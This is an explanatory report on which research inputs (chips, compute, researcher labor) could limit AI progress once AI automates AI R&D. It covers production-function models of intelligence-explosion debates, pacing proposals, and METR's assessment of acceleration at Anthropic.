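# Which inputs could limit the pace of AI progress once AI does the research

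## The inputs to AI research and what a workable limit needs

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the science and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. It uses skilled people, computer chips, electricity, data and many experiments. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work, and the number of people able to do it helped set the speed of progress. AI systems now do a growing share. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was developing AI about twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year before, according to an independent analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). As AI takes over more of the work, anyone who wants to measure or slow progress needs to track or restrict some input other than researchers.

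### The steps of AI research

There is no widely accepted account of what AI researchers do day to day. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get chips. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, collect data and keep experiments from crashing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) presents the same activities as a sequence of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results.

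Choosing an idea mostly takes time and judgment. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster from text with the duplicate pages removed. Researchers have plenty of other ideas too, and somebody has to decide which are worth testing. To design the experiment, an engineer writes code that trains two small models, one on the original text and one on the cleaned text, and decides how to compare them. This step uses labor and data. Running the experiment uses chips and electricity. Sometimes researchers only have to start the program, but in a large experiment they have to spread the work over many machines and watch for signs of failure. Analysis takes more labor, plus a little chip time to put test questions to both models. The results often lead to another idea, and the cycle starts over.

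When enough ideas have passed their tests, the company combines them when it trains its next full-size model. This final run needs the same inputs on a far larger scale. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) that an advanced system requires tens of thousands of specialized chips.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and gives each category its own inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs to the category for running things are a test and its supporting software, and the output is a set of results. Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a task list based on human habits would miss the work that matters. A limit on chips or electricity is less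 exposed to that problem, since an AI system needs both whatever method it follows.

### Compute, training, inference and software progress

Compute is short for computing power. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations according to Heim and colleagues, so a thousand such chips running at full speed could do the job in about 28 hours. Companies also measure compute in hours of chip use. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two.

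Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. Given the words "the cat sat on the", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "mat" slightly more likely. Pretraining repeats this over a huge amount of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that this is the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

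Inference is the computation that runs a finished model. When a customer asks for a translation of a letter, the model produces it by inference, and the model's internal numbers don't change. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call inference that serves customers "external inference" and all other inference "internal inference". Internal inference includes tests of new models, the company's own coding agents and the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training, so training and inference overlap. A research agent, meaning an AI system that writes code, plans experiments or analyzes results, also runs on internal inference, so its labor appears in the company's accounts as compute.

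Software progress means gains in AI ability from better algorithms and data with the same amount of hardware. *When AI builds itself* describes a small example, a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test uses a small model and a goal that people fixed in advance, so its results don't imply equally large gains in a company's real training runs.

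Much of a company's compute therefore goes to neither customers nor the final training run. Dean and Larsen count four main activities as capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more able: running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference for these purposes.

### Why scarce researchers slowed the field

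The shortage of researchers limited the pace of AI progress, though nobody had designed it to. Every step of the work took someone's time. A new researcher takes years to educate, and even a brilliant one has to sleep and can follow only a few lines of work at a time. A company could buy more chips faster than it could find more people with good ideas for using them. The limit also needed no enforcement, because no company could get around it by copying its best scientist.

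Once a company has a model able to do a researcher's work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues expect such copies to work around the clock and much faster than people. Most of what the company pays for research labor then goes to compute. In one AI safety project that Anthropic reported, agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour, though people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. According to Anthropic, writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute.

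People disagree about what becomes scarce next. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint essay by two groups of writers, one of which expects AI to transform the world within about a decade and the other a gradual change like that of earlier technologies. Both groups think that until AI can do virtually everything that top human experts can, automating one part of research will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because other parts will hold it back. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck could be people's ability to review code as fast as Claude writes it, or the supply of chips and electricity. The company also holds that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments can run at once and how soon the results arrive. If that is right, compute is the natural candidate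 for the next limit, but the claim comes from inside one company, so the other inputs need to be considered as well.

### Four tests for a limit

An input can matter a great deal to progress and still be a poor thing to limit. Four properties decide whether a limit on it could work:

- Measurability: whether the company that uses the input can put a reliable number on it. Hours of chip use are countable. The quality of a research idea is not.
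- Verifiability: whether an outsider can confirm that number without taking the company's word for it. In the international setting, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines the term as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying.
- Ease of evasion: how cheaply a company can respect the wording of the limit while carrying on much as before, either by doing the work in another way or by doing it out of sight.
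- Leverage: how much AI progress slows when the input falls by a given amount. If halving an input slows progress by a twentieth, its leverage is low. If halving it slows progress by nearly half, its leverage is high.

Most of these ideas come from existing work on AI governance. Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than other inputs because large collections of chips are hard to conceal, their use can be counted, and chips are physical objects that a seller or government can withhold. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from someone. These arguments cover measuring, checking and evading, but not leverage, since an input may be easy to count and still have little effect on progress.

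In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition of capabilities research under which a large cut in its compute greatly slows progress. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers, and the slowdown must persist when companies rename or rearrange their activities to escape it. Estimates of leverage should therefore measure the slowdown that remains after companies have adapted. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that a crude rule treating everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all their conditions, but they prefer a narrower rule because it leaves compute free for safety research and outside customers.

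*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two basic ways a company can evade a limit on compute. It can give auditors a false account of the chips they can see, or it can do the forbidden work on chips they do not know about. Better records help only with the first problem, while the second calls for an inventory of all the company's compute.

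For comparison, an authority that wants to protect a stock of fish can limit the number of boats, the days each boat spends at sea, or the weight of fish that crews bring ashore.

| Limit on | Measuring it | Checking it from outside | Evading it | Leverage over the fish taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | Count them | Easy: boats lie in harbor | Fit bigger engines and nets | Weak if the remaining boats fish more |
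| Days at sea | Keep a log | Needs a tracking device or a harbor watch | Fish longer hours with better gear | Stronger, but it fades as gear improves |
| Catch | Weigh it | Needs inspectors wherever boats land | Land fish in secret, or throw dead fish overboard | Strong if the figures are honest |

A fishing authority cares about the size of the catch, which is harder to check than the number of boats or their days at sea. Boats are easy to count, but limiting their number leaves owners free to make each one catch more with better nets. In AI research, chips correspond to boats, hours of chip use to days at sea, the ability of the resulting models to the catch, and software progress to better nets. The comparison fails in one respect, because a research agent can improve the software it runs on, while a boat cannot design its own nets.

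### What pacing means

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach AI of a given ability, which is close to Lifland's definition. The idea spread during 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support the development of tools for pacing. Others use the word more loosely. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) uses it to mean choosing the speed of development, faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot. Leicht contrasts this with a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it. Leicht also complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

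The proposals vary widely. Lifland gives the example of an unconditional cap that would hold AI R&D to 10% of a company's compute for as long as the rapid acceleration lasts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers an if-then rule that would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would apply only once a company crossed a threshold, and would push its resources toward spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for pacing but considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI R&D as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

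Some proposals require particular safeguards with little mention of speed, but enforcing them usually still involves limiting inputs. A rule that requires a company to monitor its research agents must specify what happens if the company doesn't. The usual consequence is a halt to training runs above a certain size, which somebody then has to verify. Most advocates of pacing are worried about risk, and speed is only a proxy for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that this proxy is imperfect, but recommends limits on compute partly because they are quantitative and verifiable.

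A person can reject all of this and still want the measurements. The two camps behind the Asterisk essay disagree about whether automated research will set off an explosion of ability or run into outside obstacles such as a lack of real-world data. But both favor more transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and both want governments to be able to track the industry. Figures on research inputs would be useful to either camp. For example, if companies kept giving research agents more compute and progress hardly sped up, that would support the writers who expect obstacles. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends publishing such information, so that outside experts can model the trends themselves. Anthropic has begun to release some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers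 how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its compute.

Toner and colleagues caution that new data might not bring the experts at their workshop closer to agreement. The experts wanted better indicators, but they held very different assumptions about how AI research works. One could interpret a rise in research compute as the start of runaway progress, while another could interpret the same rise as a company paying more for each new result.

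## How research labor and compute combine to produce progress

How much the loss of an input slows progress depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Suppose a company loses half the chips it uses for experiments. Progress hardly slows if its researchers can learn nearly as much from the remaining chips by choosing their tests more carefully, but it slows by almost half if every promising idea needs a large test before anyone can rely on it. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

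### A formula for research effort

Most writers on this question use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

F = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor and F is the research effort they produce together. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labor. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about 2%. The inputs are substitutes, like gas and electric heating, if the elasticity is above 1 (r above 0), and complements, like cars and fuel, if it is below 1 (r below 0). At r = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1 − a).

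If today's compute and labor each count as 1 and a = 0.5, then F is also 1. If labor then grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the effect on F depends on r. With r = −0.4, L^r shrinks toward zero and F approaches 0.5^(1/−0.4) = 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so unlimited labor would make research at most about 5.7 times as fast as it is today. With r = 0, F is the square root of L, so it keeps growing as labor is added.

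| Research labor multiplied by | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The four columns are fairly close for a tenfold increase in labor but differ enormously for a thousandfold increase, which no research field has ever experienced. Past data on ordinary changes in staff and equipment are therefore a poor guide to r.

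Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the speed at which algorithms improve as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

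### When the labor runs on compute

Once research agents do the work, the labor term becomes:

L = inference compute used for research ÷ compute needed to run one copy

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large a workforce of AI researchers could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume that agents as good as human experts would need no more compute to run than today's models.

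Once AI agents do research, a cut in compute can reduce research labor as well as experiments, because the agents also run on chips. Suppose progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, and a rule cuts a company's research compute from 64% to 15% of a fixed total. The company keeps 15/64, or about 0.234, of its former research compute. If people supply all the labor, or if the rule doesn't reduce the agents' compute, only the experiments shrink, and progress falls to 0.234^0.45, or about 0.52, of its former rate. If agents supply all the labor and lose compute in the same proportion as the experiments, progress falls to 0.234^0.55 × 0.234^0.45, or about 0.23, of its former rate.

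These results depend on two exponents that nobody has measured and on a Cobb-Douglas formula, which assumes that r = 0. The example also leaves out duplicated work, hidden chips and any later gains in efficiency. The company in the example can move compute between agents and experiments, but doing so would not help, because with these exponents the best division is always 55% for agents and 45% for experiments, however much compute it has.

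Agents also create a feedback loop. Better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies, and those copies may find even better algorithms. If the loop keeps speeding up progress without more chips, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses "foom" for a loop that accelerates and "fizzle" for one that dies down.

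Whitfill and Wu derive that if labor and compute are substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which they consider possible. If the two are complements, fixed compute caps F, and the loop accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were that high, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the value of r largely determines whether an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

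The simple formula counts copies without accounting for how good each one is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this formula, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the tasks that AI can do from those that only people can do. In this model, an explosion requires rapid growth in both the share of tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each unit of inference compute. With chips and human staff held constant, 49% of the simulations ended in an explosion. Work per unit of compute was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The model includes only the compute that runs the agents, so the 49% does not account for limits on experiments, the bottleneck that most of the debate is about.

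### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies' purchases changed with prices. Their data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for labor, while a weak response would suggest it cannot.

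There are two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The raw-compute version, in which K is the amount of research compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and makes the two inputs strong substitutes. At that value, there would be no ceiling on how far extra labor could speed up research.

In the frontier-experiments version, K is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu calculate K by dividing research compute by training compute, and they include a factor for learning from smaller experiments, since a company that can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.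 At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

The results differ so much because operations became cheaper as chips improved, while the largest models grew so quickly that testing an idea at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they were shifting their spending toward an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one product can replace another. If it is measured in frontier experiments, the input was getting more expensive, and buyers spend a larger share on such an input when they can't manage without it.

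The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The most serious problem is the figure for research compute. According to a news report, OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assume that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their calculation for this version also controls for training compute, so a research figure set at a fixed share of it adds no information. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends entirely on changes in headcount.

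The ratio itself may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently, but their figures differ even on whether research or final training used more compute.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, with DeepMind alone and with other ways of calculating prices. Research labor and compute were always strong complements in the frontier-experiments version. They were usually substitutes in the raw-compute version, but one change to the compute price calculation lowered the estimated elasticity to 0.89, just below 1, which would make them complements.

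Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They see the main unknown as whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody has shown how far this works.

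### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Writers at Epoch AI lacked good data on AI research, so they drew on evidence from other industries. They argued that machine learning is an experimental science, that experiments need compute, and that most inputs in the rest of the economy are complements. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to an r of roughly −0.4. The Epoch AI writers concluded that if AI research is similar, an explosion driven by software alone would die out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

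The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by its researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck, but doubts that factory studies are a good guide to when that would happen. These studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital, while an explosion would involve increases of many thousandfold. They also tend to measure what happens soon after a change. Given more time, firms reorganize their work around whatever is plentiful, and long-run data fit an r close to 0. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganize research in days or weeks. Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six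 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

Estimates from other industries put r between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's speed, even with unlimited numbers of the best possible researchers. Davidson also considers any limit below 10 times implausible. Such researchers could stop failing experiments early, remove inefficiencies from every part of the software, and work on improvements that need little testing, such as the tools that surround a model. They could also run experiments at a thousandth of the size, which a washing machine factory has no equivalent way to do.

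The most important disagreement is about what K should measure. Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many agents and twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any value of r, so the ceiling disappears. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models use the same improvements, which raises the standard for a near-frontier test.

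Davidson replies to the skeptic that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

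This is good evidence against the extreme view that labor is useless without more frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if compute stopped growing, because total experiment compute and the number of researchers both rose steeply over the same years. Some algorithms also bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which improves large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the past progress attributed to software may therefore have depended on growing compute.

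Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only once there is enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI ability would eventually stop improving, however many ideas the agents produced. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is therefore proportional to growth in compute, and a software-only explosion is impossible. This result follows from how they built the model, so it is an assumption rather than a finding. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they might look for other kinds, which could make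 an explosion more plausible.

Davidson estimates that r is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would do little to limit progress early in an explosion but could become a serious constraint once research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson puts the chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware, at 10% to 40%.

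### Simulations with constant compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports simulations of what might follow once AI can fully automate AI research. In the scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so research labor grows 900-fold. The number of chips never changes. Because the outcome depends on quantities that nobody knows well, Forethought ran the model many times with different values:

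- The initial speed-up of software progress ranged from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, meaning the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labor doubles, ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The remaining room for improvement before software reached its limits ranged from a millionfold to 10^16-fold.

Returns above 1 make each doubling of software quicker than the last. At the median, each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten years' worth. Forethought doesn't trust the exact numbers and describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

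Forethought's estimated returns fell considerably when it held compute constant. It started with an estimate of about 4, then lowered it to 3 because the compute available for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger and larger machines on which to find new algorithms. It then lowered the estimate again, to a median of 1.2, because improvements would become harder to find.

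But the simulations can't settle the dispute over a bottleneck, because they use a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights for labor and compute. This formula sets r to 0, so fixed compute slows progress but never caps it. Forethought's own interviews with AI researchers, conducted for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, suggest a slightly lower r. The researchers expected experiments to hold back progress even with abundant AI labor, and guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. The average answer was about 5, which Forethought converts into software progress about 10 times as fast. With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labor gives a factor of 10 when r is about −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's range.

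The weight on compute matters too, even without a ceiling. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast in about a year and a half. But Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) shows that if compute has a weight of two-thirds in a Cobb-Douglas formula, extra labor contributes only a third as much as the simple estimate implies, so the returns fall below 1 and the feedback loop dies out.

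Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that the loop can sustain itself yet. They roughly calculate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, productivity rose by at most about 9% per point, and that figure relies on a generous survey of Anthropic's engineers. They believe the effect is getting stronger, but while it remains below the threshold, steady progress depends on a growing supply of people or compute.

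### Which inputs gain leverage

The production function can also show how much research slows when compute is cut. Suppose agents have already increased research labor a thousandfold while experiment compute has stayed the same, and a rule then halves one or both kinds of compute. With equal weights and no duplicated work, the immediate slowdown in research is as follows.

| Value of r | Halve experiment compute | Halve the agents' compute | Halve both |
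|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (complements) | 48% | 5% | 50% |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 2% | 49% | 50% |

If the Epoch AI writers are right that the inputs are complements, the pace of research depends almost entirely on experiment compute. The company has more agents than it can keep supplied with results, so losing half of them changes little. If Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate is right, the agents can work around a shortage of experiments, and only a limit on the agents themselves slows research much. Davidson's range lies between these cases. At r = −0.2, halving experiment compute would slow research by about 43%, and halving the agents' compute by about 14%.

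Cutting both kinds of compute by half cuts research effort by half at every value of r, so the effect of a limit that covers both doesn't depend on who is right. Duplicated work would make the slowdown smaller, and so would any compute the company took from customers or hid. But slower progress also delays the improvements that would have made the agents cheaper to run, so the loss can grow over time.

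The effect of limiting the size of training runs is harder to judge. In the frontier-experiments version, progress depends on how much research compute there is relative to the largest run. A rule that capped the largest run but not research compute would let a company run more experiments close to the permitted size. The rule would prevent the company from building a bigger model, but it might speed up the search for better algorithms at the permitted size.

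## How far AI has replaced researcher labor so far

No published estimate comes close to a thousandfold increase in research labor, the largest in the examples above. At Anthropic, which gave outside researchers unusually broad access to its data, the increase may be around tenfold, and people's time still limits progress. AI writes most of the company's new code, but it can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

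### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside the company, ending on October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

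METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is spread across the test tasks, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

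The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

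Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the rate of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have results that someone can grade, which excludes much of the work of deciding what to study.

METR used evidence beyond test scores, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether labor or compute now limits research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports only that METR found no obvious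 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### The dispute over AI's share

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

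METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Research compute is another matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew as well, and that counting it separately brings AI's share below half. The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes it faster to turn an idea into an experiment. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.
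2. Those experiments need chips. If researchers become twice as productive, the company has a strong incentive to double its research compute so that they aren't left waiting.
3. Tadepalli combines the two inputs with the labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 formula, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.
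4. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% to the labor that AI supplies and 36% to the extra compute. The other 20% has other causes.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI's contribution includes the compute that a company buys because AI made its researchers more productive. Without AI, the company in the example would not have had the extra labor or the same reason to buy the extra chips, so in that sense AI caused the whole doubling. But if the company had used AI without getting more research compute, progress would have been only 46% faster. Anyone deciding what to limit needs this second comparison, and Tadepalli concludes that it supports rules restricting research compute.

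The second step is the weak point because Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from the company's incentives. If chips were hard to get, or worth more when serving customers, research compute would have grown less than labor and AI's share would be higher. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total includes compute used to serve customers, so it doesn't show whether growth in research compute sped up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

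### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Whether automated research caused a speedup matters in practice because a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments, depends on it. As Cotra explains the July 2026 version, this threshold for dramatic acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to automated research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

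Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

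By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes it already has. Both conditions are open to dispute. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest earlier period, but Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, and measuring from that slow period would make the later acceleration look larger. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is also harder to apply, because AI and compute grew together and each made the other more useful.

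### How much more productive researchers have become

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have increased research labor by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates the increase by working backward from the doubling. AI ability depends on training compute and software, and growth in training compute has not sped up, so all of the acceleration must come from software. If each had supplied half of past growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speedup.

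Software progress in turn depends on labor and experiment compute. If the two have equal weights and experiment compute has followed its earlier trend, labor must have increased by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli's argument would lower it, because faster growth in experiment compute would account for more of the speed-up.

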